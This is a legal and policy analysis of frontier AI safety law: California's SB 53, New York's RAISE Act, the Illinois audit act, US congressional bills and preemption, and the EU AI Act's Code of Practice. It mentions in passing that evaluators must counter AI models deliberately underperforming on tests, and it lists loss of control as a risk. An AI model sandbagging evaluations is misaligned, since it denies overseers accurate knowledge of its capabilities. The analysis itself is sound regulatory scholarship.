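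SB 53 also lacks the power that SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General to seek an injunction against an unsafe release. But it preserves remedies under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

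### The one-page framework under SB 53

The company whose single page promises only to "consider" testing would break SB 53 as soon as it counted as a large frontier developer, because the page omits most of the ten topics. It could fix this in an afternoon by adding a vague sentence on each missing topic, such as that it engages outside assessors where it sees a need, that senior managers choose appropriate safeguards, or that it secures its weights in line with its business needs. A court could find some of these sentences too empty to count as protocols, but the law sets no standard for how much is enough.

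The company can then lawfully release its new model untested, because it promised only to consider testing. The law bars misleading statements, so the company's transparency report may not imply that assessments took place when they did not. An attentive reader would therefore probably notice that they are missing.

Suppose instead that the company does run a test and learns that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If its framework leaves the response to management's judgment, the company can publish a summary of the result and release the model the same day. ARI likewise objects that the law does not require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk even after finding one. A victim might later sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

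So a developer may lawfully promise little, as long as its framework covers every required topic and it does not overstate what it is doing. It can be penalized up to $1 million for each broken promise, but only if the Attorney General learns of it.

### The case for gathering evidence first

Defenders of SB 53 argue that California did not know enough in 2025 to write a good safety standard, and that it will learn through disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues described the science of AI evaluation as immature and recommended "evidence-generating policy", or rules that produce the information later rules will need. Their report endorsed no particular bill. After SB 53 passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for measures of this kind.

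*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, gives the fullest recent statement of the reasoning behind the law. It starts from the dilemma in the first *International AI Safety Report*, between acting too early and acting too late, and adds that developers hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 therefore relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

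Suppose five developers publish their thresholds for dangerous hacking ability, along with their tests and results, and one of their models later causes a serious incident. Officials can check which companies' tests would have caught the danger, and legislators can then require those tests. A judge applying SB 1047 in its first year would have had to choose between the tests without that record.

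The tobacco industry's history partly supports the argument. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco companies knew smoking caused cancer and concealed it, which delayed regulation. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its protection for employees would make such concealment riskier for an AI developer.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, also warned in a letter the committee quotes that competition could give developers growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. If every large developer must publish, none can gain an edge by not publishing. This argument is persuasive for disclosure but much less so for safety programmes, because a developer can still spend less on safety as long as it discloses the change within 30 days.

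SB 53 also leaves gaps in the evidence it collects. Assessments are optional, so officials get the least evidence from the companies that test least, which are the ones they most need to know about. The legislature called for "standardized" reporting in its findings, but the law standardises only the topics, so two developers can measure the same danger in ways that can't be compared. Because the internal-use summaries and incident reports are confidential, independent researchers will see them only in aggregate, if at all.

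This argument supports only disclosure, which SB 1047 would also have required, through published protocols and audit reports, along with reasonable care. To prefer SB 53, one has to believe that a duty of care would have done harm in the meantime, which it might have done if it had written bad practice into law or slowed useful work. Such harm is plausible from a detailed technical rule but less plausible from a duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes as the field learns. In its letter, Anthropic criticized SB 1047 for "prescriptive technical mandates", a description that fits the bill's shutdown requirement better than its duty of care.

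Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up independent evaluation, get more information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write this one, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on this one has joined OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in how strict California's next law is, though the report's recommendations would generally place more demands on them.

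### The case against

ARI called SB 53 a good first step but objected to making it the national standard. Its paper identifies four gaps: nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, no rule says how good the commitments must be, no agency can update the requirements, and no official can act in an emergency. The objection about updating applies mostly to Congress, which can take years to amend a law that California could amend in a session. The other three apply equally to the state law. The paper also quotes Newsom, who said the bill "does a little, not enough".

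SB 53 gives the state limited power in an emergency. A member of a company's safety team may lawfully warn the Attorney General that a model poses a substantial danger to the public, even if the company has fully followed its framework. But under SB 53 the Attorney General can only pass the warning on to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or another state agency, and would need a different law to stop the model's release.

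Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes the theory behind the statute, which is that investors, customers and the press will discipline a company once they know what it is doing. The essay argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. But a label can do some good without solving obesity, so the useful comparison is with a world that has no labels. The essay's stronger point is that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions without making them show that the precautions work. Publicity is also a poor remedy for this kind of harm, since customers may go on liking a product until someone uses it to attack other people.

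The essay also gives the law an average score of 1.75 out of 5 against a set of principles for responsible AI. A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, rates ten principles and finds none better than partly met. Neither score should carry much weight. Both mark SB 53 down for having no rules on the quality or origin of training data, which was never its purpose. The essay also credits SB 1047 with banning models that failed "defined safety tests", but that bill defined no tests and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The two pieces do identify real gaps in SB 53. It does not ban deployment, require independent audits, create a dedicated regulator or give injured people a right to sue, and its only enforcer has hundreds of other priorities.

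The essay suggests that disclosure won because it inconveniences powerful companies without threatening their business. The bill's history is consistent with that. The committee explained the September amendments as a response to "opposition concerns", and the San Francisco Public Press reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The concessions may also have been necessary to get the signature of a governor who had vetoed the last bill, in which case a stronger bill would not have become law.

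### The audits that left the bill

For about two months in 2025, SB 53 included a way to check whether companies kept their promises. Amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030. The auditor would have had access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing.

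The auditor had to determine whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework over the past year, and whether any parts of the framework were too unclear to judge compliance.

The committee argued that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams, but it conceded that the auditing industry was young. During the consultation on the draft California Report, commenters had warned that evaluators lacked agreed standards and often could not get access to the models. The bill delayed the audits until 2030 to give the industry four years to grow, but the September amendments removed them as one of the concessions to opponents. An immature market is a better reason to delay an audit requirement than to drop it, because few firms will train AI auditors for work that no law requires.

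Neither question concerned the framework's quality, so a company with low standards could have passed every year, and the audits would not have turned SB 53 into a law about conduct. But under the second question, auditors would have had to report phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to the state, because they cannot verify compliance with them. No other part of the law would have discouraged vague drafting.

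Without audits, the Attorney General has to rely on the sources ARI lists: media reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. These work best for public failures, such as when a company releases a model without the safety report its framework promised. If engineers run a promised two-week test for only two days, perhaps a dozen people know, all of them company employees. In the invented example above, the company already gained by skipping its $5 million test when the state had an even chance of catching it. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to $50,000.

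Removing the audits has made no practical difference yet, because the first one was not due until 2030. Even under the stricter July bill, California would have relied on tip-offs to enforce developers' duty to follow their frameworks for the first four years, when legislators expected to be learning from the evidence.

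## New York, Illinois and Congress: laws and bills after SB 53

By July 2026 New York and Illinois had adopted most of SB 53's text. New York's legislature started with a much stricter bill but dropped the bill's conduct requirements to get the governor's signature. Illinois added the kind of annual audit that California's legislators had removed. In Congress, much of the debate is now about whether states may keep passing such laws.

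### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and forbade it to deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amending bill in January (New York State Senate, 2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It replaces the original article with a close copy of SB 53.

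| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Content of the framework | Reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm | A detailed description of how the developer handles ten topics |
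| Safeguards | Appropriate ones, whatever the framework promises | Those the framework promises |
| Limit on deployment | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk |
| Outside audit | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Within 72 hours, but mostly for events that hurt someone |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
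| Injunctions | Yes | No provision |

The final act dropped both the safeguards duty and the ban on risky deployment. It still bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that releases a model without filing a statement can owe $1,000 a day. Once it has filed, it can lawfully release a model it has never tested, unless it promised a test in its own framework.

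Earlier drafts of the bill required annual audits, but legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed, so Hochul had no audit requirement to remove.

The June 2025 text was tougher than SB 1047 in that New York's Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to $10 million for any violation, whereas California's would have needed actual harm or an imminent threat to win one. New York's ban on deploying dangerous models covered a company's own use of them, except for training, development or evaluation. The final act counts only making a model available to others as deployment.

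The June text gave judges less guidance than SB 1047, however. It did not define "appropriate" safeguards or "unreasonable" risk, and unlike SB 1047, it did not list factors for courts to consider, such as how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors'. If someone else used a model to cause a disaster, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and other precautions could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. New York's Attorney General would have had to argue these points about disasters that had not yet happened.

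The company with the one-page framework would still have failed to comply with that version, because its page contained no detailed testing procedure and no protections that would reduce the risk. Under the final act, it has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York's Attorney General therefore has a better argument against a framework with one vague sentence per topic, but a company can still comply by describing a lax procedure in detail.

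### Hochul's reasons

Hochul raised concerns about the original bill in her approval memo, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) deals with practical matters. It lets developers describe the limits of what they know about incidents involving models that others have modified, and it promises a new office to receive reports and "help facilitate transparency and safety". Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) describes the law's aim as "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety". None of this explains what was wrong with requiring appropriate safeguards.

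Politics explains more of the changes. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. According to the final act's own findings, AI systems could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", but the amended act requires neither.

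### What New York added to California's law

New York improved on SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, although the definition of an incident is California's narrow one. A repeat violation can cost $3 million. Large developers will pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A company needs the office's agreement to report on its internal use of models less often than every three months. But the act has no whistleblower section, so New York gives safety staff less help than California does in reporting a broken promise.

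The office may also write rules to implement the act. The legislature mentioned extra reporting and publication requirements, such as information after an incident, but did not give the office express power to set a safety standard. A rule requiring particular safeguards would be hard to defend as a way of implementing a duty to publish.

In May 2026 Gounardes introduced two bills that would change this. One of them (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" and to review them every year. This short bill would turn the RAISE Act into a law on safety conduct without changing its other provisions. Developers already have to follow their frameworks, so minimum standards for frameworks would also set minimum standards for what developers do.

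His other bill, in the New York State Senate (2026), would require an outside verifier to check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. The verifier would also report where the framework was too vague to check, whether the company had redacted more than the law allows, and whether its public statements matched the verifier's findings. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the office could do this work. If New York passed only this bill, it would get much better evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks, but the frameworks could still be weak.

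### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports, and only five senators and no House members voted against it. The act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and annual audit requirements begin a year later.

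The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's ten topics, its duty to follow the framework and its definition of a critical safety incident. Each large developer must also hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and forbid copying.

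The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Like SB 53, the section on frameworks sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The auditor can object if a topic is missing or the company breaks a promise, but has no standard for judging whether a promise is too weak.

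Suppose the company with the one-page framework pads it out to cover all ten topics, but still promises only to "consider" testing new models for dangerous capabilities. In March it releases a powerful model without testing it. The auditor finds a record of a meeting where managers discussed testing for five minutes and decided against it. The company passes the audit because it did consider testing, as it had promised.

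A competitor has promised that outside biologists will spend two weeks on every new model before release. It gives them nine days with one model and releases it after they find nothing worrying. The auditor has to consider whether this is a material deviation, and it probably is. The competitor then has to publish an audit that records a failure, and may owe a penalty. Customers who compare the two audits could easily conclude that the company that tested nothing is the safer one.

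The auditor's review of internal controls may reveal that a company gives its safety staff no authority, but it does not measure whether the safeguards are adequate. Illinois also does not require the auditor to assess whether any parts of the framework are too unclear for anyone to judge compliance, a question included in the audit that California considered. A developer can therefore make its audit easier to pass by writing a vague framework.

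The audits should still make broken promises much harder to hide. In the example from California, a company that skipped a promised $5 million test faced an expected penalty of as little as $50,000. Suppose audits raise its chance of having to pay to 90%. An earlier print of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the expected penalty would be at most $900,000 for the first violation and $2.7 million for each later one. The company would still save money by skipping the test unless bad publicity cost it at least the difference.

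These audits will matter outside Illinois too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide. A company will probably publish one framework for all three states. If it does, the attorneys general of California and New York can read the Illinois audit and sue under their own laws. From 2028, California could therefore get some of the evidence it lost when its legislators removed audits from SB 53. But even if all three states imposed the maximum penalty for the same first violation, the total would be $3 million, less than the cost of the test.

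### Proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would impose a conduct duty. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a model unless its developer took part in the programme and supplied the information the department asked for. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, so a two-day violation would cost more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

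The bill requires developers to let the government test their models, but its ban on deployment does not depend on the results. A company that would prefer not to test its model would learn what the model can do, but could still release it after an alarming result unless Congress or another law stopped it. The bill leaves that gap to a later system of federal oversight, which the department would have to design for Congress.

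The leading proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is based on disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, but it also goes beyond the state laws in two ways.

Its "very large frontier developers", a group with higher revenue and development spending, would need continuing assessments by licensed outside organizations. According to BillTrack50, these assessors would check whether a developer's framework adequately mitigates catastrophic risk. Illinois does not require its auditors to check this. The company with the padded framework would pass in Illinois but should fail under this bill, provided that the assessor sets a high standard for adequacy. An assessor who simply compared frameworks across the industry might accept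 weak ones.

The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the penalty for disobeying at up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power. But an emergency order works only if the government learns of the danger in time, and it would not cover a risk that is unreasonable but not yet imminent.

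The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Trahan began to rework the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

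The White House has meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for an auditor, but it is not legally enforceable. Under the Illinois law, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty from 2028 if a signatory dismissed its auditor.

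### How a federal floor can become a ceiling

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states by statute from regulating a subject at all. A federal safety law can set a floor, which lets states require more of developers, or a ceiling, which makes the federal requirement the most that any state may demand.

Imagine that Congress copies SB 53 and bars the states from adding further duties on catastrophic risk. New York then passes Gounardes's minimum standards bill, and the new office it creates requires every large developer to test for biological weapons capability before release. A developer sues, and the court strikes down the rule. The company that promised only to "consider" testing now complies with every frontier safety law in the country. Congress has stopped the states from requiring testing without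 ever deciding that testing was a bad idea.

This could happen under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate people who use AI. If "new" means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, Illinois would keep its audit but New York could not copy it. The federal assessment would partly make up for this for the very large developers. A developer just below the size threshold for that assessment would face no federal check on the quality of its framework, and no state could add a new audit.

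A state might argue that a duty of reasonable care falls outside the three areas of transparency, audits and reporting. Developers would reply that Congress meant to settle how the country manages catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide, and the uncertainty alone might discourage a legislature from passing such a duty.

Trahan's revised summary, published on 19 November, replaces the clause with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. This solves the main problem but leaves courts to decide what counts as more protective. For example, Illinois requires audits of whether a company keeps its promises, while the FRONTIER Act requires assessments of whether the framework is good enough, and neither requirement is simply a stricter version of the other. Trahan could avoid much litigation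 by stating that a state may require both.

Earlier attempts to limit state AI laws went further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can still discourage states from passing one.

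In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace several state laws, including those on frontier developers. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year block and predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" it in court.

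Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, had already met federal resistance to a modest AI bill of his own. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes his proposal for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Like SB 53, it largely left the content of the plans to developers. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate. Legislators who choose transparency to avoid a fight over preemption may therefore still face one.

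### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims may live in a state that never regulated the model's developer. A strict New York law would also affect products used in Texas, though Texans did not elect New York's legislators. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Unlike state auditors, federal agencies also have classified knowledge about weapons, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would draw on it.

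A more practical argument for national rules is that state laws could be inconsistent. Representative Scott Peters argues for "clear, uniform" standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at the December panel Keith covered that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most.

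These costs are real for AI law in general but small for the laws on frontier developers. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and much of the same wording. A small business is unlikely to train a model above 10^26 operations, and if it did, it would be exempt from the framework and audit duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Schruers's association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from assumed faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three similar statutes.

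States can also reduce duplication themselves by accepting compliance with federal rules in place of their own. New York's office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Illinois goes further and will treat a developer as complying with its act if the developer meets a designated federal standard that includes equivalent reporting and independent audits.

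A uniform federal rule could be strict or lenient. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest protections the states have adopted, which would also give companies a common national standard. A federal ceiling on state rules is easier to accept if the federal law imposes a demanding conduct duty, since states would then have less reason to add their own. If the law requires only disclosure, states would give up the power to require safeguards in exchange for a rule that three of them already have.

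## The European Union: a duty to mitigate risk, with thresholds set by the developer

A conduct duty has been in force in the European Union since August 2025. The AI Act states it in general terms, and a much longer, voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet it. A company that signs the code still writes its own safety framework and sets its own danger thresholds, as it would in California. But the European regulator, unlike California's Attorney General, can tell the company that its thresholds are too lax.

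### Article 55

The provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, places four duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), and adequately protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

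The duty to mitigate is a conduct duty because it does not depend on anything the company has promised. Article 55 states it very briefly, without the qualifiers in SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care against unreasonable risk. Read literally, Article 55 might allow a developer to comply by reducing a risk slightly, or it might require the developer to eliminate the risk entirely. Neither reading is sensible, so the Commission and eventually the EU's courts have to decide how much mitigation is enough.

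The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk and sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The Act also covers more developers. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test, so the well-funded start-up that California excuses from writing a framework would have to comply in Europe. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the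 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or let companies contest the presumption quickly.

A company could argue that the duty does not apply to a powerful model it uses only in its own laboratory. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. SB 53 at least requires a summary of any assessment of internal use.

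### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code and published the final text in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission (2025), companies can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the duties for the most advanced models. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

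Its main measures divide the decisions as follows.

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Chosen by the signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Any further systemic risks that its own review finds |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not reached | Where each tier lies |
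| Acceptable risk | A written justification and a safety margin | How much risk to accept and how wide a margin to leave |
| Release | No release unless the company has found the risk acceptable | The finding itself |
| Model evaluations | State-of-the-art methods, open-ended testing and attacks on the safeguards | The particular tests |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
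| Safeguards | Appropriate and robust against attempts to get around them | Which safeguards |
| Security | Protection against insiders and skilled private hackers, using listed measures or equivalents | Which other attackers to defend against |
| Framework updates | A review at least every 12 months, a changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days | What to change |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to detect incidents |

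The Code generally sets the procedure and lets the company choose the level of protection. The requirements in the middle column are still stricter than those of SB 53, which requires only the tests, safeguards and outside assessors that a developer promises.

### Setting the tiers and deciding to release

For each of the four listed risks, a signatory must define capability tiers and explain which safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also explain how using these tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. The safety margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around.

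If the company does not find the risk acceptable, it may not proceed with the model's development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It must also withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. On its own, this rule would be only an adherence duty, like the Seoul promise. Article 55 adds an outside standard, because a company that accepts too much risk may have failed to mitigate it as the Act requires.

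Companies choose how much risk they will tolerate, but a signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies cannot adjust their criteria to suit a release because they must define them in advance. This is only partly true, because a signatory can also update its framework. For example, a company that learns in March that its next model will cross its biological weapons tier in June could raise the tier in April, record the change in the changelog and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days.

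The Code does make that manoeuvre riskier than it would be in California. The changelog must describe how and why the framework changed, although *Silent Revision* points out that neither the EU nor California requires developers to identify every change. More importantly, each update must keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice accepted among developers, so a company can't justify a weaker tier merely by showing that its competitors have weakened theirs.

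SB 1047 had a weaker defence against that problem, because a court would have compared each developer's protocol with those of its competitors. But identifying the forefront is harder than comparing documents, and the AI Office would need good technical staff to show where it is.

### Tests, outside evaluators and security

The Code regulates how well companies test but does not name a required test, so it should go out of date more slowly than a law that names one. Evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it. They must use techniques that reduce the risk of the model deliberately underperforming, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example for most risks and methods.

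In the Illinois example, an auditor would probably fault the company that cut a promised two-week test to nine days, but not the one that promised only to consider testing and did none. Under the Code, releasing a model without testing it is clearly a breach. Nine days also looks short, whatever the company promised, though the company could try to justify it.

In addition to doing its own testing, a company must have outside evaluators test a new model before release unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The earlier model may never have been assessed under the Code, because a company can use any model released before the chapter's publication as the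 reference if it has enough information about that model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The second exception applies if the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. It can show this with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then count the lack of an outside test as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but a company could come to use it routinely if its terms deter good evaluators.

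These evaluators test the model itself, unlike the auditors in Illinois. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

The security measures are the most concrete part of the Code. They include a register of every device that stores unreleased model weights, 256-bit encryption, background checks on staff who can reach the weights, and a review of access rights at least every six months. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It must protect its models against attackers including private ones comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The threats it can expect determine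 whether it must also be able to stop a foreign intelligence service. A model is exempt if anyone can already download the weights of a stronger one, since a thief would gain little.

### More for the regulator, less for the public

A company must give the AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, how the company decided to proceed, and what would invalidate that reasoning. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The European report must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means.

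The AI Office does not approve models in advance. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline, provided it sends an interim version with its main reasons. A model could therefore be in wide use before any official has read the test results. For its most capable models, the company must generally send an updated report every six months.

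The AI Office receives signatories' frameworks unredacted, but the public gets much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 is stricter on this point, because it requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions. An outside researcher can therefore compare two companies' promises in California but may find only summaries in Europe.

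Incident reporting requirements are stronger in Europe. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody was hurt, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. It may also have to reassess its framework after a near miss that suggests the risk is no longer acceptable.

### The one-page framework under the Code

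To sign the Code, the company that promises only to "consider" testing would have to add tiers, reasons for accepting risk, and a description of its processes to its page. Adding these in vague terms might be enough in California, but it would not be enough under the Code, which requires the company to carry out a full risk assessment before release whatever its framework says.

A company that doesn't sign can do without a framework, because Article 55 never mentions one. But the article requires the company to evaluate its model, so releasing an untested model breaks the Act directly. The company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

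So a signatory may not lawfully promise little, while a non-signatory need not promise anything but must still mitigate risk. Neither faces a separate penalty for breaking a promise. The Commission fines companies for violating the Act, and a broken promise is only evidence of a violation. A company that replaces a promised test with a better one may still comply with Article 55. This removes much of the reason for a careful company to promise less in its framework, though an ambitious promise still gives the AI Office something specific to ask about.

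### A framework that is followed but inadequate

Suppose a signatory sets its biological weapons tier at the point where a model can design and make a new pathogen without human help. It tests its next model thoroughly and finds that the model cannot do this but can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It concludes that the risk is acceptable, releases the model without extra safeguards, and reports all of this accurately. It has complied with California's SB 53 because it kept its promise and told the truth.

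The AI Office could object that the company has not followed the Code, which requires a tier to be "appropriate". The Code's description of biological risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and a tier that ignores help to novices misses much of that risk. The Office could also object that the company has broken Article 55 of the Act, because it identified a systemic risk and did not mitigate it. The second objection provides the legal ground for a fine, since the Act is binding and the Code is voluntary.

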